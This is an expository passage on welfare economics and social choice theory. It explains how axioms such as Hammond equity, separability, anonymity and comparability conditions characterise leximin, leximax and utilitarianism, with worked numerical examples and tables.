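If we replace continuity with separability, the result is leximin. Bosmans and Ooghe state this without proof, but it follows quickly from the first half of the proof they do give. For example, if the first person has 2 in both vectors, and the lowest value among the others is 5 in the first vector and 4 in the second, separability lets us change the 2 to 10 in both. The worst-off people now have 5 and 4, so the first vector is strictly better. The same method works however many of the lowest ranks are tied, because we can raise everyone at those ranks above the worst-off of the others.

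Strong Pareto would not be enough to guarantee that a rule breaks ties the way leximin does. Consider a rule that compares the worst-off first and, if they are equally well off, compares the sums. It satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and weak Hammond equity but, unlike leximin, ranks (2, 4, 30) above (2, 5, 9). It violates separability, because changing the shared 2 to 10 reverses this ranking.

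### Preferring perfect equality

Sakamoto's *perfect equity* axiom is even simpler. If everybody is equally well off in u but not in v, and each state is better than the other for somebody, the axiom ranks u strictly above v. It never compares two unequal states, so it might seem to leave room for many views about how to trade off one inequality against another.

Adding strong Pareto removes most of that freedom, because every rule that satisfies both it and perfect equity must agree with maximin's strict rankings. To compare (2, 5, 9) with (1, 20, 20), place (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) between them. Strong Pareto ranks (2, 5, 9) above this equal state, and perfect equity ranks the equal state above (1, 20, 20), so by transitivity (2, 5, 9) is better than (1, 20, 20). The same argument works whenever one state's worst-off person has more than the other's, since some equal state then fits between the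 two. It does not require anonymity.

Strong Pareto and perfect equity do not imply leximin, because they cannot rank an equal state between two vectors whose worst-off people are tied. For example, strong Pareto ranks an equal state below (2, 5, 9) only if nobody in it has more than 2. But strong Pareto then also ranks it below (2, 4, 30), and perfect equity does not apply. Leximin satisfies both axioms, and so does the rule that compares the worst-off and then the sums, but leximin prefers (2, 5, 9) and the other rule prefers (2, 4, 30).

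Bertil Tungodden and Peter Vallentyne reached the result while looking for an alternative to leximin. In *Egalitarianism* (2000), Tungodden had started from the complaint that Rawls's absolute priority for the least advantaged is too demanding. *On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism* (2004) examines a possible alternative, the view that society should promote equality except where this conflicts with Pareto efficiency. Tungodden and Vallentyne found that some versions of this view are incoherent and that the coherent ones share what they call leximin's "monomaniacal focus" on the worst-off.

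Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, reports two premises that together imply perfect equity. The first is that perfect equality is more equal than anything else. The second is that the more equal of two states is better whenever neither is Pareto-superior to the other or to a rearrangement of it. Barrett also reports that Tungodden's 2000 paper reached leximin itself by adding separability and a further condition on equality, which together yield Hammond equity.

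One solution Tungodden and Vallentyne suggest is to reject contraction consistency, the condition that an option among the best in a set must remain among the best in any subset that contains it. Anyone who chooses the best options according to one fixed ranking of all states satisfies this condition. Rejecting it therefore means giving up a social welfare ordering altogether, rather than just choosing a different one.

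Another possibility is to give priority to a group instead of one person. Rawls spoke of the least advantaged as a group and allowed some adding up within it. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, show that many definitions of the group still give priority to the single worst-off person. Suppose the group consists of everyone below the average, and a state is better if everyone who is in the group in either state has at least as much and at least one of them has more. In both (1.5, 31, 31) and (2, 2.5, 2.5), only the first person is below the average, so the second state is better, although the other two people lose 28.5 each. This is the middle step of Bosmans and Ooghe's proof, and the rest follows as before. Tungodden and Vallentyne find that trade-offs within the group are possible if the cut-off depends only on the lowest level, for example if the group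 includes everyone below twice that level.

Barrett argues that these derivations fail as egalitarian arguments. Perfect equity was supposed to rest on the general principle that the more equal state is better when Pareto efficiency does not decide. The distribution (1.99, 2.01, 2.01, 2.01, 2.01) is far more equal than (2, 2, 100, 1000, 10000), so it is better by that principle. But maximin ranks the second higher, because its lowest value is 2 rather than 1.99. The premises meant to establish maximin therefore contradict it on any sensible account of degrees of equality. Barrett proves that such conflicts arise for every conception of equality that meets a few standard conditions, such as being transitive, counting Pigou–Dalton transfers as equalising, and being unaffected when everybody gains the same amount.

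The objection is good, but it applies to the justification for perfect equity rather than to the axiom itself, which leximin satisfies without contradiction. Barrett accepts that maximin might have a different defence, such as the prioritarian view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. That defence would have to explain why the priority is absolute. Perfect equity alone implies that 1.5 for everyone is better than a state in which one person has 1 and a billion people have 1,000. A moderate priority for the worse-off does not justify that ranking.

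### Liberal non-interference

Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani proposed an axiom with a quite different motivation, the idea from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* that society should not turn against people because of a misfortune that affects nobody else.

Together with anonymity, strong Pareto and completeness, either Mariotti and Veneziani's *harm principle* or the *weak harm principle* of Lombardi and colleagues characterises leximin. Both principles start from a state u that is strictly better than a state v. Person i then loses some welfare in both states, so that u′ᵢ < uᵢ and v′ᵢ < vᵢ, but is still better off in the first (u′ᵢ > v′ᵢ), while everybody else's welfare stays the same. The harm principle requires u′ to be strictly better than v′. The weak harm principle requires only that v′ not be strictly better than u′, which permits a tie. Lombardi and colleagues argue that fully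 reversing the ranking would punish i a second time for the loss.

To see how the weak version leads there, suppose that, contrary to leximin, society strictly prefers (1, 9) to (3, 4).

1. By anonymity, society also prefers (9, 1) to (3, 4). The first person now has the highest level in one state and the lowest in the other.
2. Let the first person fall from 9 to 3.5 in one state and from 3 to 2 in the other. The states become (3.5, 1) and (2, 4), and the first person still does better in (3.5, 1).
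3. By the weak harm principle, (2, 4) must not be strictly better than (3.5, 1).
4. But (2, 4) is better than (1, 3.5) for both people, and (1, 3.5) is a rearrangement of (3.5, 1). By strong Pareto and anonymity, (2, 4) is strictly better, which is a contradiction.

So (1, 9) is not strictly better than (3, 4). They cannot be equally good either, because (1, 9) would then be strictly better than (2.9, 3.9), which the same argument rules out. By completeness, (3, 4) is strictly better. For larger societies, Lombardi and colleagues repeat these steps rank by rank. They also show that replacing strong Pareto with weak Pareto and continuity leads to maximin.

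Lombardi and colleagues argue that the weak harm principle has no egalitarian content. That claim is harder to defend for the original harm principle, which implies Hammond equity when combined with anonymity and completeness. If society's ranking violated Hammond equity in the example, the first person could fall to 4 in one state and 1 in the other, and society would have to prefer (4, 1) to (1, 4), contrary to anonymity. The weak version permits a tie there, so this contradiction does not arise. A rule that counts how many people reach a decent standard of living satisfies anonymity and the weak harm principle but not Hammond equity, because it allows one person to be pushed far below the standard to lift another above it. Even a dictatorship can satisfy the weak harm principle and strong Pareto, if a fixed order determines whose preference counts next when the dictator is indifferent.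 Lombardi and colleagues conclude that anonymity plays a large part in producing the egalitarian outcome.

The axiom's restriction to losses matters just as much. Lombardi and colleagues measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. If we replace every level x by 1 − x and reverse the ranking, losses become gains and the worst-off become the best-off. Their theorem therefore also shows that an axiom protecting people after gains, instead of losses, characterises leximax. Mariotti and Veneziani had earlier considered a principle that covers both gains and losses, and found that only dictatorships satisfy both it and weak Pareto. The priority for the worst-off therefore comes from protecting people only after losses.

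Like Hammond equity, the weak harm principle ignores the size of gains and losses. A utilitarian prefers (9, 1) to (3, 4) because the first person has 6 more and the second has only 3 less. After the two losses, the first person's advantage has shrunk to 1.5, while the second person's disadvantage is still 3. The reason for the original preference has gone, so reversing it is not a punishment. Someone who thinks that the size of a benefit matters will therefore reject the weak harm principle for the same reason as Hammond equity.

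### Hammond equity without Pareto

All these characterisations assume that more welfare is better. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2018), in *Inequality measurement with an ordinal and continuous variable*, ask what the strict version of Hammond equity implies together with anonymity alone. Their answer involves a second rule, *antileximax*, which extends minimax in the way that leximin extends maximin. It prefers the state whose best-off person has less, then the state whose second best-off person has less, and so on. (Leximax, by contrast, prefers more at the top.)

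All the quasi-orderings that satisfy the two axioms agree that u is better than v exactly when leximin and antileximax both rank u higher. This happens when u has more at the lowest rank where the sorted vectors differ and less at the highest such rank. The ranks in between do not matter. For example, (1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9) is better than (1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 9), although the two middle values are equal in the second vector and unequal in the first. Two equalising changes turn the second vector into the first: one raises 2 to 3 and lowers a 5 to 4, and the other raises the remaining 5 to 6 and lowers 8 to 7. Gravel and colleagues prove that whenever leximin and antileximax agree, at most n − 1 such changes are enough, not counting rearrangements.

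The equity axiom does not settle disagreements between leximin and antileximax. Leximin prefers (2, 5, 9, 40) to (2, 4, 30, 35), while antileximax prefers the second because its best-off person has less. An equalising change turns (2, 4, 30, 35) into (2, 5, 9, 35), and under strong Pareto, raising the last person from 35 to 40 is a further improvement. Gravel and colleagues show that adding strong Pareto settles every such disagreement in leximin's favour, so only leximin remains. If we assume instead that less is always better, only antileximax remains. That assumption makes sense when the numbers measure something unwanted, such as the amount of waste each person has to take.

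Applied to welfare, antileximax prefers (0, 0, 0) to (2, 5, 9), which would mean making everyone worse off for the sake of equality. Hammond equity and anonymity allow this preference, so only the Pareto axiom prevents leximin from levelling down.

Strong Pareto does not have this decisive effect when the equity axiom is the milder Pigou–Dalton principle. Leximin and utilitarianism both satisfy that principle, anonymity and strong Pareto, but they rank (2, 5, 9) and (2, 4, 30) in opposite ways. The principle also assumes that we can tell when one person's gain equals another's loss, which we cannot do from the order of welfare levels alone. Gravel and colleagues therefore regard Hammond's kind of change as the natural replacement for the Pigou–Dalton transfer when only that order has meaning.

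## What follows if only levels of welfare can be compared between people?

Hammond's theorem assumes an axiom that favours the worse-off. In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers derived leximin with almost no assumption about equality, by letting a rule compare only levels of welfare between people. Their argument builds on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concludes that one person must be a dictator. When levels are comparable and names don't matter, the dictator is instead whoever holds a particular rank in the order from worst-off to best-off.

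### Arrow's dictator

In Arrow's setting, which allows no comparisons between people, we can apply a different increasing function to each person's numbers without changing the ranking. Suppose a society of two people, Ann and Bob, moves from (1, 4) to (2, 3), with Ann's level written first. Ann gains and Bob loses. Any other change in which Ann gains and Bob loses is the same change on different scales, so the rule must rank the outcomes before and after it the same way. For example, we get the change from (50, 1000) to (51, 0) by applying one increasing function that turns Ann's 1 and 2 into 50 and 51, and another that turns Bob's 3 and 4 into 0 and 1000.

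That verdict cannot be a tie. If (2, 3) were exactly as good as (1, 4), then (3, 3) would be exactly as good as (1, 4) too, since Ann again gains and Bob again loses. That would make (3, 3) and (2, 3) equally good, which contradicts strong Pareto. So either Ann wins every conflict or Bob does.

For larger societies, d'Aspremont proves that the only rules satisfying strong Pareto and this invariance axiom are those that follow a fixed list of people. The first person on the list decides, the second decides if the first is indifferent, and so on.

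Sen showed in 1970 that dictatorship still follows if the sizes of each person's own gains are meaningful. The only permitted functions then have the form aᵢ + bᵢu, with separate numbers aᵢ and positive bᵢ for each person. The ranking of two vectors depends on two numbers per person, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so these functions can change two vectors in any way that arbitrary increasing functions can.

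Anonymity conflicts with any such hierarchy. If Ann's level always decides the ranking, (4, 1) is better than (1, 4), although the two vectors differ only in who has which level. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that without comparisons between people, the only anonymous ordering treats all vectors as equally good, which violates even weak Pareto.

### From a person to a rank

Under ordinal level comparability, welfare numbers may be transformed only by applying the same increasing function to everybody's. A rule may therefore use the fact that Ann is worse off than Bob in both (1, 4) and (2, 3). In the change from (50, 1000) to (51, 0), Bob falls from above Ann to below her, so no single increasing function turns the change from (1, 4) to (2, 3) into this one, and a rule can treat the two differently. A rule can now satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto, as leximin and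 leximax do.

The theorems in this section assume that a single ranking of welfare levels is already given. It could come from an observer's ranking of positions, like the one Hammond started from. D'Aspremont recalls that the economist Elisha Pazner applied Arrow's theorem to such rankings. If observers disagree and we combine their rankings under conditions like Arrow's, one observer is a dictator.

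Gevers (1979), in *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings*, studied orderings that satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity and ordinal level comparability. Every such ordering makes some rank r a kind of dictator, in that u is strictly better than v whenever u[r] > v[r], whatever happens at the other ranks. This is the rank-dictatorship theorem, which d'Aspremont describes as the analogue of Arrow's theorem for comparable levels.

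Anonymity lets us sort every vector from worst-off to best-off. With three people, some vectors have their lowest level between 0 and 10, their middle level between 10 and 20, and their highest level between 20 and 30. A single increasing function can stretch or squeeze the levels inside each band without changing those in the other two. For these vectors, one common function therefore has the same effect as three separate functions, one for each rank. This is Arrow's setting with ranks in place of people, so one rank must dictate. A chain of small changes, similar to the one in the proof of Hammond's theorem, extends the result to vectors that do not fit into separate bands.

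Choosing between two vectors by which has the higher level at more ranks might seem fairer, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The method is anonymous and uses only comparisons of levels. Take X = (3, 12, 21), Y = (2, 11, 23) and Z = (1, 13, 22). X beats Y at the two lower ranks, Y beats Z at the lowest and the highest, and Z beats X at the two upper ranks. This is the same kind of cycle as in Condorcet's paradox of majority voting.

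Kevin Roberts proved a more general theorem in 1980 that does not assume anonymity. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives its conditions as unrestricted domain, independence of irrelevant alternatives, weak Pareto and no individual dictator. If only levels are comparable, the welfare of society in each state is the welfare of one person in that state. The rule may identify this person by name, by rank or by both. For example, social welfare might be the welfare of whichever of Ann and Bob is worse off, regardless of Carol's. If anonymity is added, the rule can identify the person only by rank.

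The simplest rules of this kind depend only on the welfare level at one rank. Maximin is the best-known example, and another uses only the median person's welfare. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call these rules strong positional dictatorships. They are continuous, anonymous and satisfy weak Pareto, but they violate strong Pareto because a gain at any other rank does not affect the comparison.

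### What happens when the dictating rank is tied

Gevers's theorem does not determine how to compare two vectors with the same level at the dictating rank. Strong Pareto then requires the comparison to depend on the other ranks. Gevers found that if no two people in either vector are equally well off, the ranks have a complete order of priority. The vectors are compared at one rank, then at a second if they are tied at the first, and so on through all the ranks.

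Gevers showed with a counterexample that vectors with ties between people need not follow this pattern. An increasing function keeps equal levels equal, so a rule can use equality itself as information. For instance, a rule for three people could compare the middle levels first. If these are tied, it could favour a vector in which the worst-off person is level with the middle one over a vector in which the worst-off person is below the middle one. If the vectors are still tied, it could compare the best-off levels and then the worst-off. This rule satisfies all three axioms. It ranks (1, 5, 9) above (4, 5, 6) because 9 exceeds 6, but it ranks (5, 5, 6) above (1, 5, 9) because nobody in (5, 5, 6) is below the middle level.

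Such rules are curiosities. More importantly, the theorem does not justify giving first priority to the worst-off. Any order of priority among the welfare ranks produces a rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and ordinal level comparability. Leximin uses one of six possible orders for three people, and one of more than three million for ten.

### How separability selects among the orders

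With three people, the order second, first, third means comparing the middle welfare levels first, then the lowest if the middle levels are tied, then the highest if the lowest are tied too. Suppose two of the people could have welfare levels of either (2, 3) or (1, 4), and the third is a bystander whose welfare is the same in both cases.

If the bystander has 0, the sorted vectors are (0, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 4). The middle levels are 2 and 1, so the rule favours (2, 3). If the bystander has 10, the sorted vectors are (2, 3, 10) and (1, 4, 10). The middle levels are now 3 and 4, so the rule favours (1, 4). This reversal violates separability because nothing has changed for the two people in conflict.

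The same test shows what is wrong with three of the other orders.

| Order of priority among ranks | Bystander at 0 | Bystander at 2.5 | Bystander at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first, second, third (leximin) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| first, third, second | (1, 4) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| second, first, third | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (1, 4) |
| second, third, first | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| third, first, second | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (2, 3) |
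| third, second, first (leximax) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

Moving the bystander changes which ranks the two affected people hold. They hold the second and third ranks when the bystander is at 0, the first and third when the bystander is at 2.5, and the first and second when the bystander is at 10. If the worse-off of the two is to win in all three cases, each rank must have priority over every rank above it, and only leximin orders the ranks this way, whereas the order must be leximax if the better-off is always to win.

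A rule that gives people priority in a fixed order by name is separable, whatever the order, because the welfare of someone unaffected by the choice doesn't change who comes first on the list. That person's welfare can change who is second worst-off, so separability is a much stronger restriction on rules that use welfare ranks instead of names. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* similarly observes that no rule based on a single rank is separable.

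Blackorby and Bossert note that when there are only two people, strong Pareto already implies separability, because a conflict between them leaves no one unaffected. Strong Pareto, anonymity and ordinal level comparability then leave only leximin and leximax.

### The theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers

D'Aspremont and Gevers published their result two years before Gevers's work on ranks, and their proof does not use the rank-dictatorship theorem. It considers conflicts between two people in which the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses but remains better off. They claim that strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and ordinal level comparability together require a rule to settle all such conflicts the same way.

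These two changes in welfare look very different. In the first, the levels of Ann, Bob and Carol change from (1, 4, 0) to (2, 3, 0), so Ann gains 1, Bob loses 1, and Carol is unaffected. In the second, they change from (40, 10, 500) to (40, 11, 12), so Bob gains 1, Carol loses 488, and Ann is unaffected.

1. By anonymity, we can rearrange the names in the second conflict so that Ann is the one who gains and Bob the one who loses. It becomes a change from (10, 500, 40) to (11, 12, 40).
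2. By ordinal level comparability, we can apply an increasing function that turns 10, 11, 12 and 500 into 1, 2, 3 and 4. The bystander's 40 lies between 12 and 500, so it must end up between 3 and 4, say at 3.5. The change is now from (1, 4, 3.5) to (2, 3, 3.5).
3. By separability, we can lower the bystander from 3.5 to 0 in both vectors. The change is now from (1, 4, 0) to (2, 3, 0), which is the first conflict. The verdict on the two conflicts must therefore be the same.
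4. The verdict cannot be a tie. If (2, 3, 0) were exactly as good as (1, 4, 0), then (1.5, 3, 0) would be too, because it involves a conflict of the same kind. So (2, 3, 0) and (1.5, 3, 0) would be equally good, contrary to strong Pareto.
5. Only two possibilities remain. Either the worse-off person wins every such conflict, or the better-off person does.

If the rule always favours the worse-off person in a conflict between two people, it satisfies the strict version of Hammond equity and is therefore leximin by Hammond's theorem. If it always favours the better-off person, the same proof with the welfare ordering reversed shows that it is leximax.

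Step 2 makes the sizes of gains and losses irrelevant. Only the order of the four levels has meaning, so a loss of 488 is treated the same as a loss of 1. Step 3 makes the bystanders irrelevant. Without it, conflicts among three people with no ties would come in five ordinal shapes, depending on where the bystander stands among the four levels, and a rule could decide some of them for the worse-off and others for the better-off. For example, a rule does this if it compares the second-ranked levels first, then the first-ranked, then the third-ranked.

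The argument about Ann and Bob in Arrow's setting has the same structure. In both cases, the invariance axiom requires all conflicts in a certain class to be resolved the same way, and strong Pareto rules out a tie, so one side wins them all. Under Arrow's axiom, the class contains all conflicts in which Ann gains and Bob loses, so the winner is a named person. When the weaker axiom is combined with anonymity and separability, the class contains all conflicts in which the worse-off person gains, and the winner is whoever occupies a certain position in the welfare ranking. D'Aspremont and Gevers accordingly describe leximin as a dictatorship of the least favoured rank that is not indifferent.

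Their 2002 survey weakens anonymity for societies of more than two people. It requires only that, for any two people, there is at least one change in which one gains, the other loses, nobody else is affected and the result is just as good as before. This condition prevents any person from winning every conflict with another person, and it requires no comparison of levels between people. Together with the remaining axioms, it implies full anonymity.

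### The minimal equity axiom

In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers narrow the two rules to one by adding an axiom they call minimal equity. The axiom is simply that the rule is not leximax, and they say that it "requires no comments".

An axiom that bans a particular rule by name gives no reason for rejecting that rule. Such an axiom could turn any theorem that leaves two candidates into a characterisation of either. The substantial result is that only leximin and leximax remain. Most readers will think the choice between them is easy, but the axiom as written does not explain why.

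D'Aspremont's 1985 survey gives a non-trivial version of the condition. It requires at least one case in which a worse-off person gains, a better-off person loses but remains the better off of the two, nobody else is affected, and the new outcome is ranked at least as high as the old one. Leximax violates this because it ranks the new outcome lower in every such case.

On its own, the requirement is extremely weak. Both utilitarianism and the median rule satisfy it. Blackorby and Bossert list maximax, which ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the best-off person, as the one strong positional dictatorship that violates it. This holds only in a society of two. If a third person's welfare stays at 10, maximax treats (2, 3, 10) and (1, 4, 10) as equally good, so moving from the second to the first makes things no worse. Roberts uses the name "minimal equity" for a much stronger condition, which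 gives people with lower welfare at least as much weight as people with higher welfare. Without separability, this stronger condition is needed to pick out the worst-off rank.

Given the other axioms, however, a single favourable case is enough. Suppose a reform would move two people from welfare levels of 1 and 1000 to 600 and 700. The total rises from 1001 to 1300, so utilitarians and egalitarians will both welcome the reform. Now apply an increasing function that leaves 1 and 1000 unchanged but turns 600 into 1.001 and 700 into 1.002. Ordinal level comparability requires that the change from (1, 1000) to (1.001, 1.002) also be an improvement. The steps above then show that the same is true of every other change in which the worse-off person gains and the better-off person stays ahead.

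Conversely, anyone who thinks that moving from (1, 1000) to (1.001, 1.002) makes things worse must, under the same axioms, reject the reform that leads to (600, 700) and accept leximax. Most people would approve of the reform and oppose the other change, but no rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and ordinal level comparability is consistent with both judgements. These axioms already exclude everything between leximin and leximax, and a concern for equality only determines which of the two remains. The theorem therefore does not show that a mild concern for equality leads to leximin by itself.

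None of the five axioms is redundant, even if we use the later version of minimal equity. Leximax violates only minimal equity. A rule that compares welfare positions lexicographically in the order second, first, third violates only separability, and utilitarianism violates only ordinal level comparability. A rule that gives named individuals priority in a fixed order violates only anonymity. The rule that treats all welfare vectors as equally good violates only strong Pareto.

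### Utilitarianism and leximin side by side

The 1977 paper also characterises utilitarianism, by allowing a rule to compare one person's gain with another's loss, but not their levels of welfare. This condition, *unit comparability*, requires the ranking to stay the same when each person's welfare uᵢ becomes aᵢ + buᵢ, where b is positive and the same for everybody but aᵢ can differ between people.

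Leximin fails this test. It ranks (2, 3) above (1, 4), but if we add 100 to the first person's level in both vectors, it ranks (101, 4) above (102, 3). The gain and the loss are the same as before, but the second person is now worse off than the first.

By the theorem, utilitarianism is the only ordering that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and unit comparability. The proof adapts an argument that John Milnor used for decisions under uncertainty. Utilitarianism ranks (1, 4, 7) and (2, 5, 5) as equally good because both add up to 12.

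1. By unit comparability, we can subtract a separate amount from each person, as long as it is the same in both vectors. Subtracting the smaller of each person's two levels leaves (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0).
2. By anonymity, we can sort them into (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1).
3. Subtracting the smaller levels again leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which are rearrangements of each other and so equally good.

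No step has changed the ranking, so the original vectors are also equally good. The same procedure works for any two vectors with equal sums. If the sums differ, we can lower everyone's welfare in the vector with the larger sum by the same amount until the sums are equal. The lowered vector is then as good as the other one, and by strong Pareto the original is better than both.

The paper sets out the two characterisations together in a table, which looks like this in the terms used here.

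| Axiom | Utilitarianism | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | used in the proof | used in the proof |
| Strong Pareto | used in the proof | used in the proof |
| Anonymity | used in the proof | used in the proof |
| Separability | satisfied | used in the proof |
| Minimal equity | satisfied | used in the proof |
| Unit comparability | used in the proof | violated |
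| Ordinal level comparability | violated | used in the proof |

Unit comparability implies separability, so a characterisation of utilitarianism does not need to assume it. If we can shift each person's scale separately, we can move someone unaffected by the choice to any level without changing the ranking. Ordinal level comparability doesn't allow this, because shifting one person's scale alone can change who is better off than whom.

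Utilitarianism also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so we can add both to its list of axioms. The two lists then differ only in the invariance axiom. D'Aspremont calls it a "disturbing conclusion" that invariance axioms alone can explain the difference between the two rules. It is disturbing because the dispute between utilitarians and Rawlsians looks like one about what matters morally, whereas the axioms that separate them here concern what we can measure. D'Aspremont and Gevers make a similar point about utilitarianism. Critics such as Rawls and Sen object that it ignores how welfare is distributed, but this is built into unit comparability, which rules out comparing levels between people. In the same way, ordinal level comparability prevents leximin from taking account of the size of gains and losses.

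D'Aspremont and Gevers rejected the argument for choosing leximin on the ground that finding out who is worse off is easier than finding out by how much. They thought that once we allow any comparisons between people, this difference in difficulty is illusory, and that the only natural axiom would permit comparisons of both levels and gains. Their 1977 paper therefore poses as an open problem which rules besides utilitarianism and leximin satisfy the shared axioms when both kinds of comparison are allowed. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, likewise calls the informational basis of d'Aspremont and Gevers's utilitarian theorem "somewhat arbitrary", since it makes gains comparable but not levels.

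## Why do leximin and utilitarianism emerge together when gains can also be compared?

Cardinal full comparability permits only changes of scale from u to a + bu, with the same a and b for everyone, so a rule may compare gains and losses as well as levels. In *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, Deschamps and Gevers (1978) solved the problem that d'Aspremont and Gevers had posed in 1977. They proved that with three or more people, every ordering that satisfies cardinal full comparability, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability is leximin, leximax or weakly utilitarian.

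Under the theorem, either a unit of welfare counts the same for everyone, or one side of every two-person conflict has absolute priority. One would expect more rules to survive, since a rule may now consider how much each person gains or loses as well as who is worse off, and most people who care about both would like some compromise between them.

### Breaking ties in the sum

All weakly utilitarian rules rank alternatives with larger utility sums higher, so they differ only in how they rank alternatives with equal sums. Some of those rankings violate the axioms.

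| How the rule treats equal sums | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|
| as equally good (plain utilitarianism) | none |
| applies leximin | none |
| applies leximax | none |
| prefers the smaller variance | none |
| prefers more for one named person | anonymity |
| prefers the higher lowest level | separability |
| prefers fewer people below a level of 5 | cardinal full comparability |

For example, (2, 5, 9) and (2, 4, 10) have the same sum and the same lowest level, so a rule that breaks ties by comparing only the lowest levels ranks them equally. If the shared 2 becomes 20, the lowest levels are 5 and 4, and the rule ranks the first vector higher, which violates separability. The variance rule avoids this violation because, when two sums are equal, the vector with the smaller variance also has the smaller sum of squares, and a person whose level is the same in both vectors adds the same square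 to each.

The theorem therefore holds in one direction only. Sakamoto stated it as an "if and only if" in 2020, but the version published in 2024 correctly states only that every rule satisfying the axioms is on the list.

### How the axioms fix a rate of exchange

In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers call the original proof too long even to sketch. Sakamoto found a much shorter one, which starts with a conflict between two people.

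Suppose Ann has 0, Bob has 3, and we move both to the same level c while everybody else's welfare stays fixed. By strong Pareto, this change is an improvement if c is 3, because Ann gains and Bob loses nothing, and it makes things worse if c is 0. There must be a threshold between 0 and 3 above which equalising is an improvement and below which it is not. Let α be the threshold's position as a fraction of the distance from the lower level to the higher, so that a threshold of 1 gives an α of 1/3.

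Cardinal full comparability makes α the same for every pair of levels. On the scale 10 + 2u, the levels 0, 3 and 1 become 10, 16 and 12. The level 1 is a third of the way from 0 to 3, and 12 is a third of the way from 10 to 16. The new scale also changes the bystanders' levels, but separability lets us restore them. Anonymity ensures that α does not depend on who the two people are either.

This number determines how much a gain to the worse-off person counts relative to a gain to the better-off one. With α at 1/3, the pair (0, 3) has its threshold at 1, and the pair (0.5, 2.4) has its threshold at about 1.13. Giving both people 1.1 is better than (0, 3) and worse than (0.5, 2.4), so (0.5, 2.4) is better than (0, 3). The rule prefers whichever pair has the higher value of (1 − α) × (lower level) + α × (higher level), so with α at 1/3, a unit for the worse-off person counts as much as two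 units for the better-off one.

### Why the rate cannot depend on who stands between

A rate of two to one seems like a sensible compromise, and rank weights of 4, 2 and 1 give that rate between neighbouring ranks. Suppose Ann rises from 0 to 1, Carol falls from 10 to 7, and Bob's level stays the same.

| Bob's level | Weighted sum before | Weighted sum after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4×0 + 2×5 + 1×10 = 20 | 4×1 + 2×5 + 1×7 = 21 | better |
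| 20 | 4×0 + 2×10 + 1×20 = 40 | 4×1 + 2×7 + 1×20 = 38 | worse |

When Bob is between Ann and Carol, they hold the first and third ranks, so a unit for Ann is worth four for Carol. When Bob is above them both, they hold the first and second ranks, so a unit for Ann is worth only two for Carol. Carol's loss of 3 is therefore acceptable in the first case but not in the second. Separability rules out this reversal, because nothing has changed for Ann or Carol.

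Choosing other weights does not help. If a bystander's position must not matter, the exchange rate between the first and second ranks, the second and third, and the first and third must be the same number r. The rate between the first and third is the product of the other two, so r = r × r, and the only positive solution is r = 1.

The contradiction also arises if we do not assume a weighted sum for the whole society. We keep α at 1/3 and start from (0, 10, 20), the levels of Ann, Bob and Carol in that order.

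1. Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 1.9, which gives (1, 8.1, 20). This is an improvement, because Bob's loss is less than twice Ann's gain.
2. Bob gains the 1.9 back and Carol loses 3.7, which gives (1, 10, 16.3). This is also an improvement, because 3.7 is less than twice 1.9.
3. By transitivity, (1, 10, 16.3) is better than (0, 10, 20). But Bob has 10 in both, so this is a conflict between Ann and Carol alone, and Carol's loss of 3.7 is more than twice Ann's gain of 1. The change should have made things worse.

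Any other finite rate except one for one (α = 1/2) leads to the same contradiction, because passing through Bob applies the rate twice. A one-for-one rate applied twice is still one for one.

Absolute priority remains possible for a different reason. If α is 0, giving both people any level above the lower one is an improvement, so a gain to the worse-off person outweighs a loss of any size to somebody better off, and there is no finite rate to compound. This is the strict version of Hammond equity, which leads to leximin by Hammond's theorem. If α is 1, the better-off person always takes priority and the rule is leximax.

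When the rate is one for one, the option with the larger sum is better in every conflict between two people, and a chain of such conflicts extends this to the whole society. For example, moving from (1, 4, 7) to (2, 5, 6) raises the total from 12 to 13. We can go through (2, 4, 6.5), and each step is an improvement because it raises the combined welfare of the two people it affects by 0.5. If the totals were equal, the steps could not all be improvements in this way, so the argument does not cover such cases and the theorem yields weak utilitarianism instead of plain utilitarianism.

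Weights attached to particular people instead of ranks also avoid the contradiction. If Ann's welfare always counts double, it does so whether she is better or worse off than Bob. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers replace anonymity with a weaker condition that, for any two people, some change that benefits one at the other's expense is neither better nor worse. This leaves leximin, leximax and the rules that strictly prefer the larger weighted sum of welfare, with a fixed positive weight for each person. Leximin and leximax are therefore anonymous even without full anonymity as an axiom, but utilitarianism needs that axiom to make the weights equal.

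Except when breaking ties between equal sums, none of the surviving rules uses all the information that cardinal full comparability allows. That information would let a rule compare, for example, how far Ann is below Bob with how far Carol is below Dan. Utilitarianism needs only each person's own gain or loss, and leximin needs only levels. d’Aspremont and Gevers therefore note that the theorem still holds if levels and gains can be compared between people, but each comparison of gains can involve at most two people.

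### Why two people are too few

In a society of two, any conflict affects both people, so separability adds nothing to strong Pareto. A rule can then trade Ann's welfare against Bob's at two to one without contradiction, because there is no third person through whom to trade indirectly.

When there are only two people, the rule that adds two-thirds of the lower level to one-third of the higher satisfies all four axioms. It gives (0, 9) a score of 3, (3, 4) about 3.33, and (1, 6) about 2.67. It therefore ranks (3, 4) above (0, 9), unlike utilitarianism, and (0, 9) above (1, 6), unlike leximin.

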